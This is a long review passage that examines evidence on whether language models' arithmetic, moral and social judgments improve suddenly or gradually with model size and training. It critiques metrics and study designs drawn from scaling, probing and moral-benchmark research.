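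The team used twelve tests, six in English and six in Chinese. On eight of them, which cover trivia, common sense, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the GSM8K word problems and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three large models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold was about the same for the two multiple-choice exams as for the two sets of word problems, which require a written number. Below that loss, scores rose gradually, without a sudden jump.

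For MMLU and C-Eval, the team checked whether the bend came from the scoring rule by plotting accuracy, the probability of the correct option (correct-choice probability) and the Brier score. The first two began to improve at the threshold. The Brier score was already falling before the threshold, but only toward 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 0.25, so the early fall shows only that the models became less overconfident. On all three metrics, the models showed real knowledge only once the loss had dropped to about 2.2.

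The same reasoning led the team to reinterpret the smooth Brier curves for LaMDA in the mirage paper. They suspected that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each Brier score by the number of options, because one published value was otherwise implausibly low. Under that assumption, a guesser would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, about 0.19 on the task with four and 0.16 on the task with five. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than that, so the smooth improvement among the smaller models would mostly be progress toward guessing with suitably low confidence. The argument depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the scores, but it is consistent with the overconfidence that Wei and colleagues found in LaMDA's smaller models.

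A threshold in the loss doesn't correspond to a fixed number of parameters. The 1.5-billion-parameter model passed it after enough training, while models four times as large stayed near chance when they had read 250 billion tokens or fewer. For a fixed amount of text, the researchers use a formula in which the loss falls with size N toward a floor:

loss = floor + (N₀/N)ᵃ

where N₀ and a are constants. Setting the loss equal to the threshold gives the smallest size that can pass it:

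smallest size = N₀ × (threshold − floor)^(−1/a)

Suppose that a is ¼, the threshold is 2.2 and the floor is 1.7. The smallest size is then 16 times N₀. If more training text lowers the floor to 1.6 without changing the constants, the smallest size drops to about 8 times N₀. The same jump can therefore appear at different sizes on a curve plotted against parameters alone, depending on how much training text the developers used.

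The loss of 2.2 has no general significance because loss depends on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens. Results from the three large models lie along the same curve, which suggests that the random seed had little effect, but three runs are too few to detect two clusters. The MMLU score is an average over all subjects, so we can't tell whether scores on Moral Disputes and Moral Scenarios began to rise at the same loss as scores on mathematics.

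Gu and colleagues (2025) found thresholds in how language models learn facts, according to Berti and colleagues. They mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, a model learned almost none of the facts in them, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds appeared in the loss on held-out text. Recalling an invented person's birthplace takes no chain of reasoning, so abrupt learning isn't limited to arithmetic or multi-step problems.

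Berti and colleagues also describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025) that seems to be evidence against sudden improvement. Sun and Wang analyzed the scores of 1,186 openly available models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They found no sharp transition with size on any of the twelve, including GSM8K and a set of difficult mathematics problems. But these models came from many developers and were trained on different amounts of text, so each would reach a threshold at a different size. An average over them would look smooth even if every family had a sharp bend, just as the average over 200 seeds did in the addition experiment.

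### Word statistics in a tiny model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for sudden change in a model with 3.6 million parameters. They trained it with five seeds on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare to write one character at a time. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Around epochs 230 to 250 of 600, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply, while the loss fell smoothly throughout training.

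They also divided the output into windows of 21 words and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. If correct words were rare, independent events, their counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Early in training, the ratio of variance to mean was close to 1 for correct words and below 1 for incorrect ones. Later it was below 1 for correct words and close to 1 for incorrect ones. Hong and Hong take this reversal, which occurred at about the same time as the change in word length, as evidence that the model had reorganized itself.

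A steady improvement in spelling would produce a similar reversal. Suppose that each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a window of 21 has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises by the same amount. The two ratios are therefore largely the same measurement, provided that each window contains both kinds of word, as the paper's description suggests.

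The model's decoding method may also have sharpened the change. Hong and Hong mention greedy decoding, in which a model always writes the most probable next character. A small shift in probabilities can then replace one character with another throughout the output, much as a small shift can flip a multiple-choice answer. The experiment used one model size and no task, so it can't show a scaling curve. It is weak evidence of a sudden change within training, and it doesn't directly concern arithmetic or morality.

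### Moral and social learning across checkpoints

Researchers have often tested sudden learning in arithmetic but have hardly tested it in morality. No published study seems to track a model's answers to moral questions across checkpoints, or to train many copies of a model and compare their moral judgments. The nearest work uses linear probes, in which a researcher runs sentences through a model, records the activations (the numbers the network computes) and trains a simple classifier to sort the sentences using only those numbers. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it to answer questions.

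Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, at 37 checkpoints spaced 1,000 training steps apart. The probes had to tell apart paired sentences that differed by a word or two, or in word order. The table gives the training step at which each kind of difference first became detectable.

| What the probe had to detect | Example of a contrast | Step |
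|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | "betrayed the woman" or "greeted the woman" | 1,000 |
| Positive or negative feeling | "excellent food" or "terrible food" | 2,000 |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | lying to "protect" a brother or to "humiliate" him | 5,000 |
| Correct grammar | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 6,000 |

Reblitz-Richardson describes the first two as sharp transitions and the last two as gradual. If so, moral content shows both patterns within one training run, as it does across model sizes in BIG-bench. The early result mostly reflects vocabulary, since words such as "betrayed" are easy to separate from words such as "greeted" without understanding the situation. The third row is closer to judgment. To check that the probe wasn't relying on particular words, Reblitz-Richardson trained it on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that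 shared almost none of the contrasting words, and it still worked.

It is hard to tell how sharp the first transition is, because the first checkpoint after the untrained model is at step 1,000, when the model had already read about 2 billion tokens. The measurements would miss any gradual progress before that point, just as comparing two sizes of PaLM may miss progress between them. The gap between the last two rows is also small compared with the noise, because the result for context-dependent moral meaning varied between steps 4,000 and 7,000 across four seeds.

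Probe accuracy on morally loaded words reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then barely changed. To detect later learning, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded how much it took to bring accuracy below 60%. By this measure, the later layers looked far more robust than the early ones, and the pattern kept changing long after accuracy had leveled off. But the activations in later layers were about eight times larger, so the same noise disturbed them less. Adjusting for this removed most of the difference between layers and most of the later change, so the apparent trend in learning came partly from the measurement, as with test scores.

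Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, examined how the model separates the kinds of moral concern described by moral foundations theory in psychology, such as care, fairness and loyalty. Each probe defines a direction among the activations. The six moral directions had an average cosine of about 0.26 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), compared with 0.013 for matched nonmoral concepts. The model reached this partial overlap early in training, well before the probes reached their best accuracy. Each probe learned its 2,049 parameters from only 64 sentences, though, so the directions may be noisy. The two studies also used the same moral sentences and the same small model, and they need replication by others.

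*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven model families before and after post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The models already had separate directions for five moral foundations before post-training, which strengthened some and weakened others. Moral distinctions therefore seem to come mainly from learning to predict ordinary text. Because the study compared only two points in each model's training, it can't show whether these distinctions appeared suddenly.

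Researchers have tested social judgment more directly. In a false-belief test, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone else moves it. The correct prediction is that the character will look in the original place. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested OLMo 2 throughout its training on 192 versions of such stories. In some versions, the character sees the object being moved and so has a true belief about where it is. During pre-training, the model developed a bias linked to the word "thinks". When a question stated what the character "thinks", the model did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Questions about what the character does had the opposite effect.

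This bias could distort a learning curve. In an extreme case, a model that named the original place whenever it read "thinks" would get every false-belief question with that word right and every true-belief question wrong. Its combined score would be 50%, the same as chance, but its accuracy on the false-belief questions alone would rise steeply as the habit formed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also isolated a direction in the activations linked to "think" and found that changing it changed the answers, which is evidence that the word caused the pattern.

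*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tracked false-belief accuracy during the pre-training of OLMo 2 and Pythia, an older open model family trained on about a tenth as much text. Improvement depended on model size and on how many tokens the model had been trained on, as did improvement on MMLU.

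## Moral and social judgment measured against model size

Several research teams have asked language models of different sizes the same moral questions. The models range from 13 million parameters, tested in 2021, to about a trillion, tested in 2026. Most scores rise with model size, but how steeply they rise depends on what the researchers count as a good answer and how they get the model to give one.

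### ETHICS scores in 2020 and 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues tested five language models on the ETHICS benchmark in 2020. They fine-tuned four of them, which means they continued the models' training on examples of the task. They gave the fifth, GPT-3, only a few worked examples in its prompt. Each part of the benchmark has a normal test set and a hard one, which they filtered to remove superficial clues to the answer. The table gives the percentage correct on each set.

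| Part and test set | Guessing | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice, normal | 6.3 | 26.0 | 32.7 | 56.7 | 59.9 | 15.2 |
| Justice, hard | 6.3 | 7.6 | 11.3 | 38.0 | 38.2 | 11.9 |
| Deontology, normal | 6.3 | 38.8 | 44.2 | 60.3 | 64.1 | 15.9 |
| Deontology, hard | 6.3 | 10.3 | 13.6 | 30.8 | 37.2 | 9.5 |
| Virtue, normal | 8.2 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 53.0 | 64.1 | 18.2 |
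| Virtue, hard | 8.2 | 8.6 | 13.5 | 25.5 | 37.8 | 9.5 |
| Utilitarianism, normal | 50.0 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 79.5 | 81.9 | 73.7 |
| Utilitarianism, hard | 50.0 | 44.9 | 49.1 | 62.9 | 67.4 | 64.8 |
| Commonsense, normal | 50.0 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 90.4 | 85.1 | 73.3 |
| Commonsense, hard | 50.0 | 48.7 | 51.1 | 63.4 | 59.0 | 66.0 |

Only the comparison between BERT-base and BERT-large isolates size. BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base, while RoBERTa-large has the same design as BERT-large but was trained on about ten times as much text, and ALBERT-xxlarge has a different design. On the normal set, BERT-large scored 5 to 8 points higher than BERT-base on justice, deontology and virtue, 2 points higher on commonsense morality and 1 point higher on utilitarianism. The utilitarianism gain is small enough to be luck, even with 4,808 pairs of scenarios. Commonsense morality had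 little room for improvement, because Indian annotators answering the same questions matched the official labels only 93.9% of the time. Two sizes can't show whether improvement is sudden or gradual, but BERT-base was already well above chance on all five parts, so none of them looks emergent on the normal set.

On the hard set, BERT-base was within about four points of chance on justice, deontology and virtue, and slightly below chance on commonsense morality and utilitarianism. BERT-large did a little better, and RoBERTa-large beat chance by 13 to 32 points on every part. With the three models ordered from weakest to strongest, improvement in moral judgment looks smooth on the normal set and nearly emergent on the hard one. Grouped scoring can't be the whole reason, because commonsense morality and utilitarianism show the same pattern without it. The filtering probably contributes, since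 a weak model that relies on superficial clues falls to chance once they are removed. The improvement from BERT-large to RoBERTa-large also came with more training text, not more parameters.

GPT-3 has more than 1,500 times as many parameters as BERT-base, yet it did far worse on four parts of the normal set and about the same on utilitarianism. On the hard set, it had the best commonsense score of any model. GPT-3 was prompted while the other models were fine-tuned, so a curve that included all of them would reflect that difference more than the effect of size.

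A model that scores well can still make strange judgments. RoBERTa-large ranked about 80% of the normal utilitarianism pairs correctly, but it rated winning $100,000 as slightly more pleasant than winning $101,000, and a half-full cup as much more pleasant than a half-empty one.

A cleaner comparison of sizes followed a year later. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used seven models built at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before, and all had read 400 billion tokens. The team fine-tuned them on the five parts of ETHICS, kept the grouped scoring, and compared two training methods. In imitation learning, the model trains only on correct answers. In preference modeling, it gives a score r to a good answer and a bad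 one, and training reduces

loss = log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good))

which is small when the good answer scores much higher.

The two methods did about equally well on the four parts with yes-or-no labels. Preference modeling was clearly better on utilitarianism, where the model ranks scenarios by pleasantness. Preference modeling also improved faster with size across the three ranking tasks, which covered utilitarianism, summaries and common sense. How quickly performance on moral tasks improves with model size can therefore depend on the training method, even when the models and test questions are the same.

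Askell and colleagues also tested an extra training stage before fine-tuning, in which models learned from millions of public comparisons, such as more and less popular answers on Stack Exchange. When the team then fine-tuned on only 500 pairs of examples, the extra stage helped models with more than about 1 billion parameters and did nothing for smaller ones. Similarly, chain-of-thought prompting improves arithmetic only in larger models. The result is an average over seven tasks, including the five parts of ETHICS, so it may not hold for each moral task.

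### The Moral Machine scaling law

The broadest comparison of moral judgment by model size uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave such dilemmas to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Some configurations are versions of the same model, or the same model with extended reasoning on or off.

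The dilemmas vary nine factors:

- the characters' age, sex, social status and physical fitness
- whether they are people or pets
- how many there are
- whether they are crossing legally
- whether they are passengers or pedestrians
- whether the car has to swerve to spare them

Ordinary models judged 10,000 dilemmas and reasoning models judged 5,000. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much the chance of sparing a character changes when that factor changes and everything else stays the same. The nine results (m₁ to m₉) describe a model's preferences. Takemoto compared them with the average human preferences (h₁ to h₉) by calculating the distance

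D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

A model scores well by caring about each factor as strongly as the average participant does. No single decision counts as right or wrong.

Distance fell as models grew, approximately following a power law:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where S is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to human preferences, and one twice as large is about 7% closer. Halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times as large. Over the full range of sizes in the study, the formula predicts a fall of about 56%.

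The power law explains half of the variation (R² = 0.50), compared with 0.47 for a formula in which distance falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in size. That difference is weak evidence for a power law, and the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first measures variation in the logarithm of the distance and the second in the distance itself. Formulas that use size without taking its logarithm did much worse, at 0.16 and 0.19. In all the successful formulas, distance falls slowly with each multiplication of size, with no threshold. This is a smooth curve in the terms that Wei and colleagues use, although Takemoto writes that moral capabilities "emerge" with scale.

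A model's distance typically differs from the fitted line by about 20 to 25%, roughly as much as a tenfold change in size would change it. Size therefore predicts the average distance well but a particular model's distance poorly. Takemoto observes from the plot that larger models lie closer to the line. This could mean that they converge on the same preferences, or only that each one answers more consistently.

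Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were closer to human preferences than ordinary models, especially at small sizes. We can use Takemoto's fitted coefficients to compare the two kinds of model at the same size.

| Parameters | Distance of a reasoning model, compared with an ordinary one |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30% lower |
| 10 billion | 20% lower |
| 100 billion | 9% lower |
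| 1,000 billion | about the same |

According to the same fit, a tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by about 24% for ordinary models and 14% for reasoning models. Extra reasoning thus flattens the moral curve by improving the results of smaller models. More reasoning can also greatly change a model's arithmetic score at a fixed size, as Ni found with Gemini 3.

### Limits of the distance measure

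Companies don't publish the sizes of closed models such as GPT and Claude, so Takemoto used other researchers' estimates. If an estimate were wrong by a factor of three, the formula's prediction for that model would change by only about 10%, less than the usual scatter.

The choice of models is a more serious limitation. Takemoto mostly used models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions, because untuned models often give unreliable answers to conversational questions. The largest models probably also received the most careful tuning. Including release date did not improve the fit, which is evidence against the explanation that training methods improved over time. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the test could easily miss a gradual trend. It also can't separate the effect of size from that of a developer's budget.

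Unlike accuracy, the distance also can't show a jump from chance. A model that chose at random would have no preference on any factor, so its distance would equal the length of the human preference vector. A model with strong but misplaced preferences would be even farther away. A small model could therefore get much closer to people by losing a strange preference, without learning anything about what people value. LaMDA's smaller models improved their Brier scores in a similar way, by becoming less overconfident.

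Combining nine factors into one distance also hides sudden changes. Suppose people had a preference of 0.3 on every factor and a model had none, so that its distance from them was 0.90. If the next larger model matched people perfectly on one factor, such as sparing humans over pets, the distance would fall only to 0.85. A complete jump in one moral preference would look like a 6% improvement, too small to distinguish from the scatter. Jumps at different sizes in different model families would also blur together, as in Sun and Wang's comparison of thousands of open models.

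The exponent also depends on the measure. If Takemoto had used squared distance, which treats errors as the Brier score does, the exponent would double to −0.20, and a tenfold increase in size would bring a 37% improvement instead of 21%. Takemoto contrasts the slow gain with steeper improvements in some other domains, but such comparisons mean little unless the measures match.

Being closer to the average participant is also not always better, because the factors include social status and physical fitness, which many people think should not affect who lives. Participants came mostly from Western countries, so the curve might have a different slope if researchers measured distance from another region's preferences.

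### Stages of moral reasoning

The Moral Machine records a model's choices but not its reasons. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) classifies models' reasons using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At the lowest stages, people decide out of self-interest or fear of punishment. At stage 4 they appeal to rules and social order, and at stages 5 and 6 to abstract principles. The team gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a question about stealing food, and asked each in three ways. Other language models then assigned a stage to every answer.

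Their list of results gives a size for seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Parameters | Average stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-30B Coder | 30 billion | 5.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 5.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 5.22 |
| Qwen3-80B | 80 billion | 5.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 5.28 |
| Qwen3-235B (Thinking) | 235 billion | 6.00 |

Larger models tended to score higher. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between size and stage was 0.52, but the lowest and highest model averages were only one stage apart. When Kasat and colleagues sorted the models into three size groups, the groups accounted for 5% of the variation in stage.

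The evidence for even this small effect is weaker than the reported significance suggests. With 13 models, a correlation normally has to reach about 0.56 to pass the usual two-sided test. The comparison of the three size groups gave a much stronger result (p = 0.003), but it treated 234 observations as independent when they came from only 13 models, with 18 from each. A model that habitually cites universal rights will do so in all 18, so the repeated observations add little evidence about size.

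The curve is nearly level because the smallest model here already averaged above stage 5 on a scale that ends at 6, which left little room to improve. The flat curves in BIG-bench were flat because every model was guessing. If moral language improves steeply with size, it must do so below 8 billion parameters, where the study has no models.

About 86% of the answers were at stage 5 or 6, compared with about 20% for human adults. Kasat and colleagues suspect that developers' tuning teaches models to sound principled without reasoning in a principled way, which they call "moral ventriloquism". As partial support, they say that a model tuned for programming scored at lower stages than comparable general models, but in their figures Qwen3-30B Coder averaged 5.33 and the similarly sized, general-purpose Qwen3-32B averaged 5.00.

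A better argument comes from comparing the models' reasons with their choices. Some models gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions that fit stage 3 or 4. This gap was widest in three mid-sized models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B) and narrowest in the largest reasoning models, so it does not shrink steadily with size. A plot of the quality of the reasons alone would not show it. The judge models may also share the bias they are meant to detect, because developers tuned them to value similar language. Three judge models agreed closely on the average stage, but they would also agree if all three overrated the same phrases.

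### Agreement with people and confidence

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured whether models agree with people and how confident the models are. They tested 22 models on dilemmas that pit breaking a moral rule against some benefit. In one, the only way to save hostages is to kill the kidnappers' leader. They asked each question 60 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and used the share of answers in favor of breaking the rule as the model's probability of doing so. They also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people.

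Sauter and Schirmer sorted the human responses to each dilemma into one of three categories: a preference for breaking the rule if more than 60% of people chose to break it, a preference for following it if less than 40% did, and ambiguous if the share fell in between. They did the same for each model and counted how often its category matched the human one. Choosing among the three categories at random would match about a third of the time.

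Of the models with published sizes, the 11 with fewer than 10 billion parameters matched people in 37% of the dilemmas on average, barely better than random. The four larger ones averaged 48%, and the seven closed models 49%. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same developers. Cross-entropy measures how well a model's probabilities fit the proportions of people choosing each action, and lower is better.

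| Model | Parameters | Agreement with people | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 35% | 1.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 45% | 1.71 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 7 billion | 50% | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 60% | 1.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 35% | 3.93 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 45% | 3.17 |

Agreement rises by 10 points in each pair, which is only two of the 20 dilemmas. DeepSeek-V3.1, which is the same size as DeepSeek-V3, matched people only 40% of the time, so the gap between two versions of one model is larger than the gap in any of these pairs. GPT-4o mini scored highest, at 65%, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 scored 45%.

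Cross-entropy got worse with size in the Llama and DeepSeek pairs, although agreement improved. Larger models tend to favor one action strongly. In the wider set of dilemmas, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave a nearly even split (40% to 60%) on 17% of questions, and larger models did so on about 6%. People often split evenly on these dilemmas, so a confident model is penalized heavily when many of them disagree with it. If Sauter and Schirmer used natural logarithms, as is usual, all 22 models had a worse cross-entropy than the 0.69 that a model would get by always giving both actions a probability of 0.5.

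In the mirage debate, a continuous metric reveals steady progress that accuracy hides. Here, larger models agree more with people's categorical judgments, but the continuous metric shows them becoming worse at representing how divided people are. Some of the smaller models had low cross-entropy mainly because they were indecisive. Their agreement was close to chance, so their indecision didn't reflect an understanding of which dilemmas are hard.

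In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty could separate disputed moral cases from clear ones. BERT-large scored 58%, RoBERTa-large 69% and ALBERT-xxlarge 56%, where chance is 50%. ALBERT-xxlarge had the best average score on ETHICS but did worst of the three on this test, which suggests that knowing the common answer and recognizing that people disagree are separate abilities.

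Sauter and Schirmer describe the fall in indecision as a "phase transition" that happens as models get larger. Their data can't support this, because only two of the models have 10 billion to 100 billion parameters and only two have more than 100 billion. The measure also counts answers whose probabilities fall inside a fixed band, so a gradual drift toward more extreme probabilities could look sudden if many answers leave the band at about the same model size.

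### Untuned models and how researchers question them

Most of the models discussed so far had been fine-tuned or post-trained. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, show more clearly what scale alone provides, but they often do badly on direct questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested whether base models know more about morality than their answers suggest, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B.

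The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses no human labels. It starts by giving a few questions random labels, then repeatedly proposes a label for another question or changes an earlier one. It usually keeps a change if it makes each label easier for the model to predict from the others. It also removes contradictions, such as judging scenario A more pleasant than B and B more pleasant than A. The final labels are the model's answers.

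Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to 2,024 statements from Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday moral judgments, and to 1,024 questions from each part of ETHICS except virtue. They scored each judgment separately, so chance is 50%. The table shows the percent correct for direct questions and for ICM with the two Llama base models.

| Test | 8B, asked directly | 8B, with ICM | 70B, asked directly | 70B, with ICM |
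|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm Bank | barely above 50 | at least 81 | about 75 | at least 81 |
| Justice and deontology | about 58 | about 80 | below 80 | about 94 |
| Utilitarianism | 52 | 60 | 76 | 82 |

On direct questions, the smaller model scores near chance on Norm Bank and the larger one scores far above it, which would look like the start of an emergent curve. With ICM, the smaller model also scores far above chance. At least some of the apparent threshold therefore reflects the difficulty of getting the base model to answer, rather than what it has learned. The chat versions of the Llama models, tuned for conversation, scored about 8 points higher than the base versions on direct questions.

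For utilitarianism, by contrast, ICM raised both models by 6 to 8 points, so the gap between them stayed above 20 points. Either the smaller model knows much less about which of two situations is more pleasant, or ICM is a poor way to bring out that knowledge. Alizadeh and colleagues favor the explanation that the task is difficult, since weighing outcomes means balancing several consequences at once. But the ETHICS questions mostly ask which of two short situations someone would enjoy more, which doesn't take much weighing.

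Model size also predicted performance poorly across families. Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the Norm Bank questions. With ICM, Mistral 7B scored 96% on commonsense morality, higher than the 93.9% that Indian annotators achieved on the same part in 2020. The model may have learned the judgments of English-speaking annotators especially well. It may also have seen some of the questions, because the dataset has been public for years. ICM also has an advantage over direct questioning because it considers many test questions together before settling on any answer.

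Prompting can also change how quickly scores on moral questions improve with model size. Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 comparisons in which a model chooses the more helpful, honest or harmless of two replies, and contributed them to BIG-bench. Even without added prompting, their larger models scored somewhat higher. When the team placed 14 sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant before each question, scores rose and improved faster with size. Scores also rose on questions about harm, although none of the sample conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request.

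Wei and colleagues put this same task on their flat list. One likely reason is the scoring. Askell and colleagues didn't simply pick the reply with the higher probability. They calculated

score = log [P(reply given the question) / P(reply alone)]

which corrects for replies that a model would find likely in any context. They report that this made a significant difference to the results. The task can therefore look flat or rising for similar models, depending on the prompt and on how researchers turn probabilities into a choice.

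### Social judgment by size

Sauter and Schirmer also tested the social ability to recognize that people feel stronger obligations to those close to them. They rewrote each dilemma in up to three ways. One version spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, one described the victim's suffering vividly, and one replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. The table gives the average increase in the probability of breaking the rule, in percentage points.

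| Change to the dilemma | Under 10 billion parameters | 10 to 100 billion | Over 100 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences spelled out | 10.8 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 8.3 |
| Suffering described vividly | 4.6 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| Someone close replaces a stranger | 3.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 12.2 |

Small models respond almost as strongly as large ones when the text states the benefit outright. Their response to relationships is much weaker, but this response more than triples from the smallest group of models to the largest, where it approaches the human figure. This is some evidence that sensitivity to social ties grows with scale. However, the two larger groups have only two models each, and the human figures come from 20 dilemmas while the model figures come from 108.

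Sauter and Schirmer checked whether the dilemmas that moved people most also moved each model most, since models and people can have similar average responses without responding to the same cases. For relationships, the correlation rose from 0.16 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.43 in Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 0.29 in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 0.32 in DeepSeek-V3. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance, and only one of the 22 models, the small Qwen2 7B, exceeded that.

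False-belief accuracy rose with size in OLMo 2 and Pythia, but this measure has a similar weakness. A higher score can come from a habit like the one linked to the word "thinks" instead of a better understanding of other minds.

Askell and colleagues had paid workers chat with two models at a time and choose the more helpful and honest reply, which gave about 6,000 comparisons. They converted these into Elo scores, as used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed up to 52 billion. The team thought the two largest models did differ in capability, and that the scores levelled off because the workers, who had only simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly, couldn't tell them apart.

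Alizadeh and colleagues tested models for bias against social groups with 8,094 statements that pair a human right with a particular group, such as whether women have the right to equal pay. Base models failed to affirm the right 12% of the time on average, chat models 10%, and ICM 4%. The larger Llama model made fewer errors than the smaller one, but Mistral 7B had the lowest error rate of the four models. All of the models did much better when the statement said that people *should* have the right, so some of the failures may be accurate reports that a group's rights are not respected in practice, rather than bias.

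As models grow, they can become better at recognizing toxic text while also producing more of it. In the Gopher study, the largest model was the best at identifying toxic comments. Askell and colleagues had their own models continue 1,000 short texts, half of them toxic, and scored the results with an automatic detector. Without any special prompt, the output became more toxic with every increase in model size. Putting the sample conversations before each text reduced toxicity. When the text was toxic, the reduction was greater in larger models, especially from about 12 billion parameters.

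## What the shape of a curve says about difficulty

A curve of performance against model size has a position (the size at which it rises), a steepness and a ceiling, and only the position bears directly on how much scale a skill needs. Gradual improvement in moral judgment seems to support two opposite conclusions. One is that values are simple and common in text, so even small models pick some of them up. The other is that moral judgment is hard, because each increase in size brings so little improvement. Both mistakenly treat the shape of the curve as a measure of difficulty.

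### Position, steepness and ceiling

Suppose that every question on a test has its own threshold, the size at which a family of models starts to answer it correctly. The score at any size is then the share of questions whose thresholds lie below that size. If the thresholds form a bell curve on a logarithmic axis,

score = Φ((log₁₀N − m) / s)

where N is the number of parameters, m is the average threshold, s is the spread (the standard deviation) in orders of magnitude, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point.

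Suppose the average question on each of two tests needs a model with 10 billion parameters. The questions on one test are nearly alike in difficulty, with a spread of 0.2. The other test mixes very easy and very hard questions and has a spread of 1.0.

| Parameters | Score with a spread of 0.2 | Score with a spread of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0% | 16% |
| 3 billion | 0.4% | 30% |
| 10 billion | 50% | 50% |
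| 30 billion | 99% | 68% |
| 100 billion | 100% | 84% |

The average question is equally hard on both tests. One curve looks emergent and the other smooth only because the questions on the uniform test are more alike. Raising the score from 10% to 90% takes a model about 3.3 times as large on that test and about 370 times as large on the mixed one.

Which test seems harder also depends on model size. The mixed test seems much easier at 3 billion parameters and much harder at 30 billion. Its scores start rising earlier because of its easiest questions, but its hardest questions need far larger models than anything on the uniform test. A score of 95% takes 440 billion parameters on the mixed test and 21 billion on the uniform one. So when scores on a moral test begin to rise at small model sizes, we can infer that some of its questions are easy, but little about the rest.

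GPT-3's addition tests each used a fixed number of digits, so the questions within a test were very similar. A test that mixed one-digit sums with twenty-digit sums would probably produce a much smoother curve. Similarly, a moral judgment test that asked a hundred variations on a single dilemma might produce a sudden jump. The hard test sets in ETHICS may show this effect, since filtering out the easy questions probably raised the average threshold and narrowed the spread of thresholds.

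The ceiling of a curve can also reflect flaws in the test rather than the limits of the skill. If one label in ten on a yes-or-no test is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, and the curve flattens there however large the models become. Moral tests are more prone to this than arithmetic tests because nobody can check their answer keys by calculation.

Even the scale at which a curve rises depends on how the model was trained as well as on the skill, as Wei and colleagues note. A statement such as "three-digit addition needs 13 billion parameters" therefore applies only to GPT-3 as it was trained in 2020.

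### Skills learned one unit at a time

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) may help explain why thresholds lie close together on some tasks and far apart on others. It proposes that networks learn in indivisible units called quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out a procedure, and a network either has it or lacks it. Some quanta help with prediction more often than others. A well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, and scaling up adds more.

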